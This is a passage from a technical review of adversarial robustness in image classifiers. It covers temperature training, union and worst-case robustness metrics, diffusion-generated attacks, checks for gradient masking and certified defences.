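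Transferred examples often expose gradient masking in image classifiers, but they would have revealed only a small part of it in DDi-AT. The model had 52.5% accuracy on texts that TextFooler had made against the ordinary model, compared with 56.5% under direct attack and 18.4% after rescaling.

### Raising the temperature during training

Raina and colleagues also used temperature as a defence, dividing the model's class scores by 200 during training but not afterwards. This makes the classes look almost equally likely during training, so training has to push their scores much further apart to reduce the loss. Defensive distillation also uses a high training temperature, and early transfer attacks defeated it on images.

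A model trained with its logits divided by a high temperature becomes extremely confident when the division is removed, so its robustness needs testing after rescaling. On Rotten Tomatoes, high-temperature training without adversarial training raised accuracy after rescaling from 18.8% to 26.8% under TextFooler and from 21.4% to 31.5% under PWWS, while clean accuracy fell by one point. Adding the high temperature to PGD, FreeLB and ASCC also raised accuracy under all four attacks tested. Across six datasets, the best temperature typically raised accuracy under attack by 4 to 14 points.

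The reason for these gains is unclear. Raina and colleagues suggest that widely separated scores make the label harder to change, but multiplying all the scores by a constant separates them just as widely without correcting any errors. The training must therefore change something else about the model. TextFooler still changes the improved model's label on about two-thirds of the reviews that the model labels correctly when they are unaltered.

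## Does robustness to plausible changes carry over to other attacks?

A defender chooses a set of perturbations before training, but an attacker can use others. Training on one kind of change can leave a network vulnerable to another. For example, one CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ noise had only 6.0% accuracy under a grid search over rotations and shifts. Anyone comparing defences needs to know how each performs against attacks it wasn't designed for, and how to combine the results of several attacks into one figure.

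### Average, worst-case and union robustness

Suppose an evaluator runs $K$ attacks on $n$ inputs, and let $c_{ik}$ be 1 if the network is right on input $i$ under attack $k$ and 0 if it is wrong. If $\mathrm{acc}_k$ is the accuracy under attack $k$, there are three common summaries:

$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \mathrm{acc}_k, \qquad \text{worst case} = \min_k \mathrm{acc}_k, \qquad \text{union} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_k c_{ik}.$$

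The worst-case figure assumes the attacker picks one attack and uses it on every input. For union robustness, the attacker can pick a different attack for each input, so an input counts as robust only if every attack fails on it.

Take ten imaginary inputs and two attacks, a rotation and a colour shift:

| | Inputs 1–3 | Inputs 4–6 | Inputs 7–10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Wrong | Right | Right | 70% |
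| Colour shift | Right | Wrong | Right | 70% |
| Either | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 40% |

The average and worst-case accuracies are both 70%, but an attacker who can use either attack reduces accuracy to 40%. If both attacks had fooled the network only on inputs 1 to 3, the union figure would also have been 70%. If the accuracies against two attacks are $a$ and $b$, the union figure can be anywhere from $a+b-1$ (or zero, if that is negative) to the smaller of $a$ and $b$. Separate accuracies therefore don't determine the union figure, so the evaluator has to record which inputs failed under each attack. In the tests of perceptual adversarial training (PAT) on ImageNet-100, the self-bounded network kept at least 37.7% accuracy against each of five attacks, and 32.5% when the attacker could use any of the five.

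Even the union figure can overstate robustness, because it covers only attacks applied one at a time. An attacker can also rotate and recolour the same image, as the composite attacks used in generalised adversarial training (GAT) do.

### Testing on attacks kept out of training

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of six attacks that they ask defenders not to train on. One limits the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of all the pixel changes. The others warp the image, alter its JPEG-compressed form, or cover parts of it with fog, snow or a striped texture known as Gabor noise. Each attack uses gradients to optimise its own parameters. The snow attack, for example, adjusts the brightness and direction of the flakes, and light snow optimised this way caused more errors than heavy random snow.

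The score for each attack compares a defence with networks trained directly against that attack. If $\mathrm{Acc}_j$ is the defence's accuracy at attack size $j$, and $\mathrm{ATA}_j$ is the best accuracy that direct training achieved at that size, the score over six sizes is

$$\mathrm{UAR} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}_j}.$$

Suppose that, at six attack sizes, direct training gives accuracies of 80%, 70%, 60%, 50%, 40% and 30%, and the defence gives 60%, 45%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%. The sums are 330 and 165, so the score is 100 × 165/330 = 50. Testing several sizes matters because an ℓ2-trained network looked robust to weak warping but failed against strong warping.

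The table shows results for ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-100. Training limits are on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. The last column gives the average score across the six held-out attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Score, ℓ∞ | Score, ℓ2 | Score, six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, limit 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, limit 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
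| ℓ∞, limit 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, limit 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| ℓ2, limit 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

Robustness from norm-bounded training carries over only partly to other attacks. The best network in this comparison has about half the accuracy that training directly on those attacks would give. Raising the ℓ∞ limit from 4 to 16 improved the ℓ∞ score by 17 points but lowered the held-out score by almost five, so a defender looking only at the ℓ∞ score would have chosen the network that was weaker against held-out attacks.

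ℓ2 training did better than ℓ∞ training at similar clean accuracy. A likely reason is that an ℓ2 attack can concentrate its changes. Spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a limit of 2,400 allows a change of only about 6 per colour value, but the attack may change a small region far more, as a snowflake does.

Kang and colleagues also trained networks against fog, snow and warping, which are plausible changes, but they needed those networks to measure how hard each attack was. Testing a network on attacks it has trained on would make the comparison unfair, so the benchmark mainly compares ordinary, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 training. The later method PAT did better than norm-bounded training in the five-attack test, which is more direct evidence for training on plausible changes.

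The accuracies are probably higher than they would be under untargeted attacks, because these attacks had to produce a particular wrong class, which is harder than causing any error. At the largest attack sizes, though, the accuracies may be too low, because the altered images could confuse people too and some of the counted errors may not be real mistakes.

### Below random guessing

*MultiRobustBench* extended this kind of test to 16 defended models, nine types of attack and 20 strengths of each, for a total of 2,880 evaluations. The attacks include norm-bounded noise, warping, recolouring, JPEG changes and changes limited by the perceptual distance LPIPS. Its main measure, the competitiveness ratio, is a model's accuracy against an attack divided by the best accuracy that adversarial training has achieved against that attack. For example, if the best known accuracies against two attacks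 are 80% and 40%, a model that scores 60% and 10% has ratios of 75% and 25%, which gives 50% on average and 25% in the worst case.

The benchmark also measures how suddenly robustness drops just beyond the perturbations used in training. A network trained against ℓ2 changes of up to 0.50 should not collapse at 0.51, but an average over widely spaced attack strengths could miss such a collapse.

Defences had made progress on average, but in the worst case every model did worse than random guessing. A trained network can do worse than chance because an attacker can look for the images it gets wrong. A random guesser ignores the image, so on ten classes it is right 10% of the time whatever the attacker does.

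The result is less surprising than it seems, because the worst case over 180 combinations depends entirely on the hardest one. A benchmark designer could lower any model's score by adding stronger settings. Attacks limited by LPIPS are also very effective, and one of them reduced a PAT network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9.8%, just below the 10% expected from guessing. *MultiRobustBench* defines the worst case as the worst single attack, so union robustness would be the same or lower.

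*MultiRobustBench* counts PAT and GAT among earlier defences designed for several attacks, so ℓ∞ training alone does not explain its result. It also found that trends seen in tests with one attack do not always hold with several. A larger network or more training data may therefore improve ℓ∞ robustness without improving overall protection.

In 2026, Talluri still ranked worst-case robustness to several attacks as the field's most important open problem, and reported a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness in leading models. The same review gives a gap of "more than 23 points" when discussing *MultiRobustBench*, so it is unclear whether the 23.5-point figure is a separate finding. The review also describes more recent work on continual training, in which a network learns to resist new attacks as they appear while keeping its resistance to old ones. This helps with attacks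 that have already been identified, but doesn't guarantee robustness to those that haven't.

### Do unrealistic examples protect against realistic attacks?

Outside image classification, perturbations must often satisfy hard constraints. A malicious program must still run after the attacker alters it, and altered network traffic must still be valid. Finding perturbations that satisfy these constraints is slow, so defenders would like to train on unrealistic examples that ignore the constraints and are faster to generate.

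Dyrmishi et al. tested this in *On the Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2023), using five datasets from text classification, botnet detection and malware detection. Depending on the domain, training on unrealistic examples either protected a model as well as training on realistic ones or gave only a limited improvement. To explain the difference, they compared the models' internal representations of the two kinds of example. Training on unrealistic examples can plausibly help when they change a model's internal features in much the same way as a real attack would, even if no attacker could produce those examples.

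Defenders therefore have no general rule for choosing a perturbation set. If they train on substitutes that take less compute to generate than realistic perturbations, they still need at least one realistic attack in each domain to test the defence.

### Attacks that start from no image at all

The attacks discussed so far all alter an existing input. In 2018, Tom Brown and colleagues proposed the unrestricted adversarial examples challenge, which removes that restriction. Defenders would submit a classifier that distinguishes birds from bicycles, and attackers could send it any picture that people agreed was unambiguously one or the other, with no limit on how far it was from an original image. A single confident mistake would count against the defence.

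Diffusion models now make such pictures easy to produce. The model starts from pure noise, and each denoising step moves the image towards a requested class $y$. An attacker can add a second direction, which raises the target network's probability $p_f$ for a wrong class $\tilde y$:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t \mid y) \;+\; s\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p_f(\tilde y \mid x_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the partly formed image and $s$ sets the strength of the attack. If the attack succeeds, people see the finished image as a $y$ but the network classifies it as a $\tilde y$.

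In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) observed that this simple version mostly produces an ordinary image with a small pixel perturbation on top. They therefore averaged the network's scores over cropped, rotated and shifted copies of the image, which cancels much of the fine noise. They also steered the image partly towards a prompt that names both classes, such as "banana and burger". The resulting images tend to include visible features of the wrong class, much like the photographs that networks misclassify without any attack.

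*VENOM* (Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao, 2025) instead tries to disturb the image as little as possible. Its attack turns off the second direction as soon as the network makes a mistake, and turns it back on if later steps undo the mistake. *ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) also adjusts the starting noise, and can copy the important regions of a real photograph into the image.

The table gives the share of images that fooled each network. The attackers made the images to fool an undefended network and then tried them on the others. In the DiffPure column, the undefended network receives the images after the DiffPure purifier has processed them.

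| Attack | Undefended network | Adversarially trained networks | With DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| NatADiff, untargeted | 99.3% | 65.3% and 66.8% | 71.3% |
| ScoreAdv | 93.4% | 57.6% and 48.1% | 18.7 points lower |
| VENOM, from noise | 99.2% | 34.7% | 43.7% |

The defended networks differ in quality, and none of these results shows how a leading norm-trained network from RobustBench would do. ScoreAdv fooled one network 48.1% of the time. Huang and Tang cite *Ensemble Adversarial Training* for that network, and the method in that paper gives little protection against multi-step attacks, even inside the norm ball. The other networks in the NatADiff and ScoreAdv rows date from the same period.

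### How much of the success comes from the attack?

Classifiers also make mistakes on generated pictures that nobody has attacked. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues generated images without the adversarial direction and found that ResNet-50 correctly labelled only 40% of them. After they removed class names that led the diffusion model to generate the wrong subject, such as "drake", accuracy rose to 72%. ResNet-50 therefore mislabelled 28% of the remaining images without any attack, and VENOM's 34.7% success rate against the adversarially trained ResNet-50 is only slightly higher. The paper gives no figure for that defended network on unattacked images, so most of VENOM's apparent success against it could be ordinary error.

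NatADiff has the same problem, though its margin is larger. Its comparison figures for clean images come from real photographs, not generated ones. The simple version of the attack, run with the same diffusion model and random target classes, is a rough substitute because Collins and colleagues say its images barely differ from unattacked ones. Those images fooled the two adversarially trained networks 31.4% and 33.5% of the time. If most of that is ordinary error, NatADiff's additions still account for around half of its 65% to 67% success rate.

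In *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) present an attack, InSUR, that generates a harmless partner for every adversarial image. An attack counts as successful only if the network gets the partner right and the adversarial image wrong. The success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of partners the network gets right. Suppose the network is right on 72 of 100 partners and wrong on the adversarial versions of 36 of those. The success rate is then 50%. Counting every mistake on an adversarial image could give up to 64%, because the network might also be wrong on the adversarial versions of the other 28 partners.

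By this measure, InSUR succeeded 62% to 76% of the time on average across six standard networks, depending on which network the attacker used to make the images. Many of those errors were between closely related classes, such as two species of shark. When Hu and colleagues required a mistake between broader categories, the rate fell to between 48% and 57%. The six networks had no defence, so these figures don't measure how well adversarial training or purification works against InSUR.

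Purifiers are particularly weak against generated images, because the misleading features can be part of the picture rather than a small perturbation on top of it. DiffPure lowered NatADiff's average success rate across nine networks only from 68.2% to 60.5%. It also caused some errors. For images that PGD had made to fool ResNet-50, DiffPure raised the success rate against the larger ResNet-152 from 5.2% to 20.3%.

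### Did the true label survive?

When there is no original image to compare against, the attacker has to show that the new image still belongs to the intended class. Only Collins and colleagues checked this with people. They showed 22 participants 60 images each and asked whether each image contained the true class, the wrong class or neither. Participants chose the true class 91% of the time, the wrong class 7% and neither 2%.

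This evidence is useful, but it covers the easier cases. The study used 148 recognisable classes out of ImageNet's 1,000, because untrained people can't reliably tell similar dog breeds apart. The untargeted attack, which has the highest success rates, aims for the class whose name is most similar to the true one. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting mistakes can be as subtle as confusing two breeds. A picture made from the prompt "banana and burger" might also show both objects, in which case neither label would be wrong.

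The other three papers rely on automatic measures:

| Attack | Evidence that the label survived |
|---|---|
| NatADiff | 22 people judged images from 148 classes |
| VENOM | Similarity to the unattacked image made from the same noise |
| ScoreAdv | Image quality and similarity scores |
| InSUR | Similarity to a partner image that the network labels correctly |

The best automatic check is similarity to a correctly labelled partner image, because a small local change is unlikely to turn one object into another. This check still depends on a classifier to confirm what the partner shows. General quality scores are weaker evidence, because a sharp, natural picture of the wrong object would score well on some of them.

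Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues found that two rival methods produced invalid images nearly half the time, which inflated their success against other networks. They concluded that, unless people remove the invalid images, only success against the original target network is a reliable measure. Results for the same attack also vary widely between papers. Huang and Tang report that NatADiff images made to fool ResNet-50 also fooled Inception v3 18.7% of the time, while Collins and colleagues report 60.1% for the targeted version and 68.3% for the untargeted one.

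### The missing test

None of these four papers reports results for PAT, GAT, AdvMix, on-manifold training or any other training with plausible changes. Their results therefore don't show whether such training protects against diffusion-generated images better than norm-bounded training does.

Training on plausible changes may help against diffusion attacks, since AdvMix and on-manifold training already use generated images, and a network that has learned to ignore misleading colours or backgrounds should be harder to fool with them. But those methods vary an existing training image, often only slightly, while a diffusion attack can compose a new scene. The result would probably depend on whether the training changes included the misleading features that the attack uses.

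Training on the new attacks directly would take a lot of computing time. NatADiff takes about 103 seconds per image on one high-end graphics card, so attacking each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images once would take that card more than four years. VENOM takes about three seconds per image in Hu and colleagues' timings, so the same job would take roughly six and a half weeks. Adversarial training would have to repeat the attack in every round. Using a fixed collection of generated images would take far less time, but it would have the same weakness as NaTra's fixed set.

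## How can real robustness be told from masking?

Researchers distinguish a robust network from one that masks its gradients by varying the attack and checking whether the accuracy changes as expected. This check can show that an attack missed some errors, but only a proof can show that it found them all.

### Attacks designed for one defence

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. If the defence later changes, the attacker must take the new version into account.

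In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) put much of the blame for failed defences on the difficulty of testing them, and drew up a checklist for evaluators. It says they should state a precise threat model, report clean accuracy, use more than FGSM, try attacks not used in training, and confirm that the attacks have converged. A later version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) goes through the list item by item, but also shows how easily it becomes a formality. Under "threat model", the paper says that the network does not mask its gradients, which is a claim about the defence and not a statement of what the attacker may do. Under "adaptive attacks", it lists two standard attacks alongside the one designed for the network.

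*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) breaks thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. Its authors read each paper for reasons why the defence might fail, studied the code, and built attacks to test their hypotheses. They conclude that a claim of robustness needs a strong adaptive evaluation, not that the techniques are worthless. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, concludes from this work that each defence needs adaptive attacks designed for it by hand.

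### More steps and restarts

If accuracy keeps falling as the evaluator adds steps, the attack had not finished. Restarting the attack from other random points shows whether the result depends on the starting point. Both checks detect a search that is too short, but neither detects one that converges to the wrong point or can't move because the gradient is zero.

Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, report a robustness result that is still too high, although it looks settled. Their module, A3, rescales a network's internal activations. The table gives results for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

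| Network | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without A3 | 49.12% | 47.51% | 44.28% |
| Trained with A3, module off in the test | 51.56% | 48.87% | 46.72% |
| Trained with A3, module on | 58.66% | 57.01% | 47.28% |

Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowers the full A3 network's accuracy by less than two points, so PGD seems to have nearly converged. AutoAttack lowers it by almost ten more. Switching the module on adds 8.1 points under PGD but only 0.6 under AutoAttack, so nearly all of the module's apparent effect at test time comes from PGD failing to find errors. Most of the three-point gain that remains under AutoAttack is present even with the module off.

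Gonçalves and colleagues argue that A3 does not obfuscate gradients, because accuracy falls with more attack steps and with a larger perturbation limit, and white-box attacks do better than the gradient-free Square Attack. All of that is true, but PGD still overstates the network's accuracy by at least 9.7 points, compared with 3.2 for the network without A3. They also don't report an obvious adaptive attack, which would be to make adversarial examples with the module off and transfer them to the full network.

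### A larger limit

An attacker with no limit on the perturbation can turn any picture into a plain grey square, so accuracy should fall to zero. If it doesn't, the attack is broken. Gomes calls such signs "quite crude tools", and the CIFAR-10 test results support this.

| Training | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, no limit | SPSA, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 29.5% | 8.0% | 0% | 39.0% | 27.5% |
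| PGD-style, with extra unlabelled data | 59.0% | 33.0% | 0% | 65.0% | 57.0% |
| Ordinary, with clipped weight gradients | 11.5% | 4.0% | 0% | 41.0% | 0% |
| Feature scattering | 67.5% | 61.5% | 0% | 67.0% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.5% | 70.0% | 4.0% | 73.0% | 39.0% |

Feature scattering passes the test with no limit on perturbation size, although PGD greatly overstates its accuracy at 8/255. Adversarial interpolation fails the test by only four points. The way accuracy falls as the limit grows is more informative than its final value. Doubling the limit lowers accuracy by 26 points for the network trained with extra data but by only six for feature scattering, which suggests that PGD can't make use of the larger limit against feature scattering.

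Sometimes an attack even becomes less effective as the perturbation limit grows. In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) attacked an object detector built from spiking units, which send all-or-nothing signals. Ten steps of PGD, aimed at lowering the detector's confidence, removed 75% of its detections at 2/255, 72% at 4/255 and 29% at 8/255. Every change allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so a good search can't do worse at the larger limit. A stronger attack, APGD with 100 steps, removed 89%.

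Kang and Baek nonetheless conclude that the gradients are informative, partly because more steps remove more detections and transferred attacks have little effect. This evidence rules out useless gradients, but it also confirms that the ten-step search stopped far short of its goal. Because the detector has no defence, this is a failed search rather than masking. The ten-step attack also reduced the detector's accuracy slightly more than APGD did, because both attacks targeted confidence and only affected accuracy indirectly. An attack that does well on its own loss can therefore still be a poor measure of what the evaluator wants to know.

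### Attacks that ignore the network's gradients

A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so white-box attacks should succeed at least as often. When they don't, the gradients are probably misleading.

PGD beating SPSA doesn't rule out masking. The network with clipped weight gradients passes the check, with PGD ahead by almost 30 points, yet PGD still overstates its robustness by 11.5 points. On feature scattering, SPSA beats PGD by half a point, or about one image in Gomes's test set, which few evaluators would treat as a warning.

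The check depends on how good the alternative attack is. A gradient-free attack often does badly whether or not the defence is robust, because it has to search thousands of pixel values with a limited number of queries. Examples transferred from an unrelated network may also be weak. For Ensemble Everything Everywhere, Zhang and colleagues got their revealing result by transferring examples from a copy of the same defence with the suspect component removed.

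### Plots of the loss and finite differences

An evaluator can plot the loss around an image by moving the image along two directions and recording the loss at each point of a grid. Spikes, steps and plateaus show that a gradient attack will work poorly. Zhang and colleagues chose one direction that led to a known adversarial example and another at random. But a plot covers only two directions out of thousands, and random ones seldom pass near an error.

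A finite-difference check compares the computed gradient with the measured change in loss. For a small step $\eta$ in direction $v$, the two sides of

$$v^{\top}\nabla_x L(x) \;\approx\; \frac{L(x+\eta v)-L(x-\eta v)}{2\eta}$$

should nearly agree. This exposes missing or wrong gradients, such as those of a defence that rounds pixel values. It can't expose gradients that are correct but lead to a harmless local peak.

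In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) use both checks to argue that their defence does not mask gradients. The defence puts a small filter, picked at random from four, in front of an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Training makes the gradients through the four filters point in different directions, so a perturbation computed through one filter should fail through the others.

Their plot is smooth and almost flat, but it covers a very small region. It extends 3/255 each way along random directions of length 1, a Euclidean distance of about 0.012. Changing every colour value of a 224-by-224 picture by 4/255, as an attack can, moves it about 6.1, some 500 times as far. They also averaged the loss over 128 random draws at every point, while their main adaptive attack averaged over five, so the plot shows a smoother surface than the one that attack used.

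The finite-difference check has a similar weakness. The gradient has a median length of 1.67 and each image has 150,528 values, so the slope along a random direction is typically about $1.67/\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or 0.004. Guesmi and Shafique report median mismatches between 0.005 and 0.008. These are as large as the slopes the check is meant to confirm, although Guesmi and Shafique consider them small. A computed gradient of zero would probably have scored about as well.

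A better test is in their appendix. They attacked one network with more random draws per step:

| Limit | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 74.55% | 64.50% | 60.79% |
| 4/255 | 57.62% | 44.39% | 38.57% |
| 8/255 | 37.51% | 24.81% | 18.47% |

In the main results, this network's accuracy at 4/255 under the same kind of attack was 56.74%, using five draws per step. Using twenty draws lowers that figure by about 18 points, and accuracy was still falling when the test stopped. Because there are only four filters, an attacker could instead run the image through all of them and average the gradients. This takes four passes per step, one fewer than the five-draw attack.

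### Planting an adversarial example

The checks so far look for symptoms. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, instead test the attack on a problem whose answer they know. They alter the defended network so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then see whether the evaluator's own attack finds it. For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

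1. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last.
2. Draw random altered versions of the image, many from well inside the perturbation set and one or more from its edge.
3. Train a new last layer that puts the inner versions and the original in class 0 and the edge versions in class 1. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on this new two-class network, starting from the unaltered image.
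5. Run a random search with about as many tries, to see how hard the problem is.

Each edge version is an adversarial example by construction, so an attack that finds nothing has failed. Zimmermann and colleagues require an attack to succeed on 95% of the images. They also rescale the new layer so that its scores cover the same range as the old layer's. Without this rescaling, a network that stops PGD through extreme confidence would lose that confidence in the test, and PGD would pass.

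The test flagged the evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defences, all thirteen of which stronger attacks could break. In one evaluation, the attack found the planted example on only 4% of the images. The evaluators had let the network's normalisation statistics change during the attack, so the network behaved differently from the one they meant to test. With the statistics held fixed and the number of steps raised from 20 to 75, the attack found the planted example on every image and cut the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

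Another defence used a detector to reject inputs that looked attacked, but its evaluators had attacked only the classifier. For such defences, Zimmermann and colleagues add an inverted test, in which the attack must find an example that the detector rejects. An attack that targets only the classifier will usually fail either the original test or the inverted one.

The two misses show the method's limits. In one evaluation, the attack worked, but the evaluators had given it the network's predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes on images that were already misclassified. The planted problem can't reveal this error because the new network classifies every starting image correctly. The other miss was feature scattering, where random search found the planted examples more than 75% of the time. The researchers couldn't make the problem harder, so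 a weak attack also passed.

Evaluators have to judge how hard to make the problem. Planting more examples makes it easier, while adding inner versions or moving the class boundary closer to the planted example makes it harder. The advice is to start with a hard version, make it easier until the attack almost always succeeds, and then compare the attack with random search. An attack that does no better than random search fails the test. Some attacks failed but still broke the defence they targeted, so a low score shows that an attack could be improved, though some of its findings may still be valid.

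### How much can a program do?

Zhang and colleagues say that breaking a defence now rarely takes new ideas, only the thorough use of known ones. A program could therefore plausibly do it.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured whether language models could break defences unaided. The model receives a defence's paper and code, and must return adversarial images. The benchmark has 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real defences. The agent that did best on the real defences broke 21% of them and 54% of the exercises. Giving the model a published attack on the defence did not help much. These figures are from March 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, so the results are a poor guide to what an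 agent can do today.

Human evaluators also face a practical obstacle, because it is hard to build an adaptive attack on a defence that doesn't run. For the benchmark, Carlini and colleagues selected 211 defence papers with public code, but after a few hours' work on each they could get the code from only 46 to run. The rest usually failed because of outdated software or missing instructions.

Talluri's program AUTO-ART instead screens defences for masking before it starts attacks that need a lot of compute. According to the paper, the screen was correct for 92% of the configurations it flagged. That figure doesn't cover the masked defences that the screen missed, which are the dangerous ones. Part of the screen measures how close an attack has come to a point where no small allowed step would raise the loss. A gradient of exactly zero also meets that condition, so by this measure alone the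 ballot classifiers' failed searches would count as finished.

### Adapting the checks to plausible changes

Several of these checks mean something different when the attacker rotates or recolours a picture. On rotations, gradient search did far worse than a simple grid search even when the network had no defence. So if gradient search does worse than random search here, that is a sign of masking only if the gap is much wider than on an undefended network.

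Widening the perturbation range doesn't have to bring accuracy to zero either. A picture rotated by 180 degrees still contains its object, and a network that ignores orientation would keep its accuracy at every angle. Enough added brightness, however, erases the object by turning the whole picture white.

When a perturbation has only two or three parameters, an exhaustive search over a fine grid is best. The space of latent codes or a set bounded by LPIPS is too large for that, so the evaluator needs several searches that fail for different reasons, such as gradient steps with restarts, random sampling, a gradient-free optimiser and examples transferred from another network. An input should count as robust only if none of these searches finds a perturbation that makes the network misclassify it.

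The planted-example test adapts well to perturbations such as rotation. The evaluator can compute the network's features for many angles, train a new last layer to give a different answer only within a narrow band, such as 16 to 18 degrees, and then run the search. A search in five-degree steps checks 15 and 20 degrees and misses the error. Repeating the test with narrower bands shows the narrowest one the search can still find, which accuracy alone does not show.

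A separate program should then rebuild each adversarial example from the original input and the saved parameters, check that every parameter is within its range, and classify the result again. A bug in the bound spoiled the first re-evaluation of Ensemble Everything Everywhere. Semantic attacks apply several changes in sequence, so there are more places where such a bug could go unnoticed. For a perturbation set bounded by LPIPS, the program should recompute the distance with the network named in the threat model.

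People have to check the last condition, that the correct label is unchanged, because no program can. They should label the altered inputs without seeing the originals.

### A protocol for rotation and brightness

Suppose a company says that its classifier withstands rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and brightness shifts of up to 0.2 on a scale of 0 to 1. An evaluator with 1,000 test pictures could proceed like this:

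1. Write down the exact set: rotate first, then shift the brightness, then clip. Include how the program interpolates pixels and fills the corners.
2. Try every whole degree and every brightness step of 0.02. That is 61 × 21 = 1,281 versions of each picture, or about 1.3 million forward passes.
3. Around the ten most damaging versions of each surviving picture, search again with a step ten times finer.
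4. Add 1,281 random draws per picture and a gradient search with restarts.
5. Plant errors of known width and record which of them the searches find.
6. Repeat everything on an undefended network and on one trained with random rotations and brightness shifts.
7. Rebuild and re-test the successful examples with a separate program, and show a sample to people.

Suppose the classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 unaltered pictures. It stays right on 780 under the gradient search, 560 under the grid, 545 under the finer grid and 540 under all the searches together. The result to report is 54%, with a standard error of about 1.6 points. Stopping after the gradient search would have given 78%. The drop of only 15 pictures from the first grid to the second suggests that few errors remain between the grid points, though very narrow ones might.

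The searches fooled the classifier on 360 pictures. If people can't recognise the object in 5 of a sample of 100, about 18 of the 360 are doubtful. For each doubtful picture, the evaluator should first look for another version that fools the classifier but is still recognisable. If none of the 18 has one, leaving them out gives 540 of 982, or 55%. In this example, the choice of search changes the result far more than the doubtful pictures do.

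### A proof instead of a search

A proof covers every member of the perturbation set at once, so masked gradients can't affect it. The two-input classifier with the score $s = 2x_1 - x_2$ has an easy one. A brightness shift $b$ adds the same amount to both inputs:

$$2(x_1+b) - (x_2+b) = s + b.$$

The input $(0.5,\ 0.8)$ scores 0.2, so no brightness shift between −0.1 and 0.1 can bring the score below 0.1, and the answer stays "positive". However, the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 contains an adversarial example at $(0.4,\ 0.9)$. The proof holds for brightness because a brightness shift moves both values in the same direction.

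For a deep network, a verifier computes lower and upper bounds on every pixel over a small interval of rotation angles, then carries the bounds through the network layer by layer. If the lower bound on the correct class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score, the network classifies the image correctly over the whole interval. The bounds loosen at each layer, so the verifier has to split the range of angles into many short intervals, and it can't handle large networks. DeepG, by Mislav Balunović and colleagues (2019), computes such bounds for rotations, shifts and similar changes. Semantify-NN, by Jeet Mohapatra and colleagues (2020), writes the transformation as extra layers in front of the network, so that a verifier made for norm balls can bound a few parameters instead of thousands of pixels.

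Randomised smoothing avoids looking inside the network. For brightness, the defence adds many random shifts to the input, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and returns the most common answer. Suppose the network gives the top answer with probability $p$, above one half. An attacker who shifts the brightness by $t$ moves the centre of the distribution by $t$. In the worst case, the top answer occupies exactly the side that the distribution is moving away from, and its probability becomes

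$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - |t|/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This stays above one half as long as

$$|t| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma = 0.2$ and $p = 0.9$, the guarantee covers shifts of up to 0.256. The argument holds only if the attacker's shift and the defence's shift add up to a single shift. They may not if the attacker's picture has already been clipped to the valid range when the defence adds its shift.

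Rotations don't add up exactly, because interpolation blurs the picture a little each time. TSS, by Linyi Li and colleagues (2021), handles this by checking many closely spaced angles, bounding how much the picture can change between neighbouring ones, and using pixel noise to cover the difference. It reached 30.4% certified accuracy on ImageNet for rotations of up to 30 degrees. GSmooth, by Zhongkai Hao and colleagues (2022), extends smoothing to changes without a convenient formula. It trains a second network to imitate them and accounts for the imitation's error in its guarantee.

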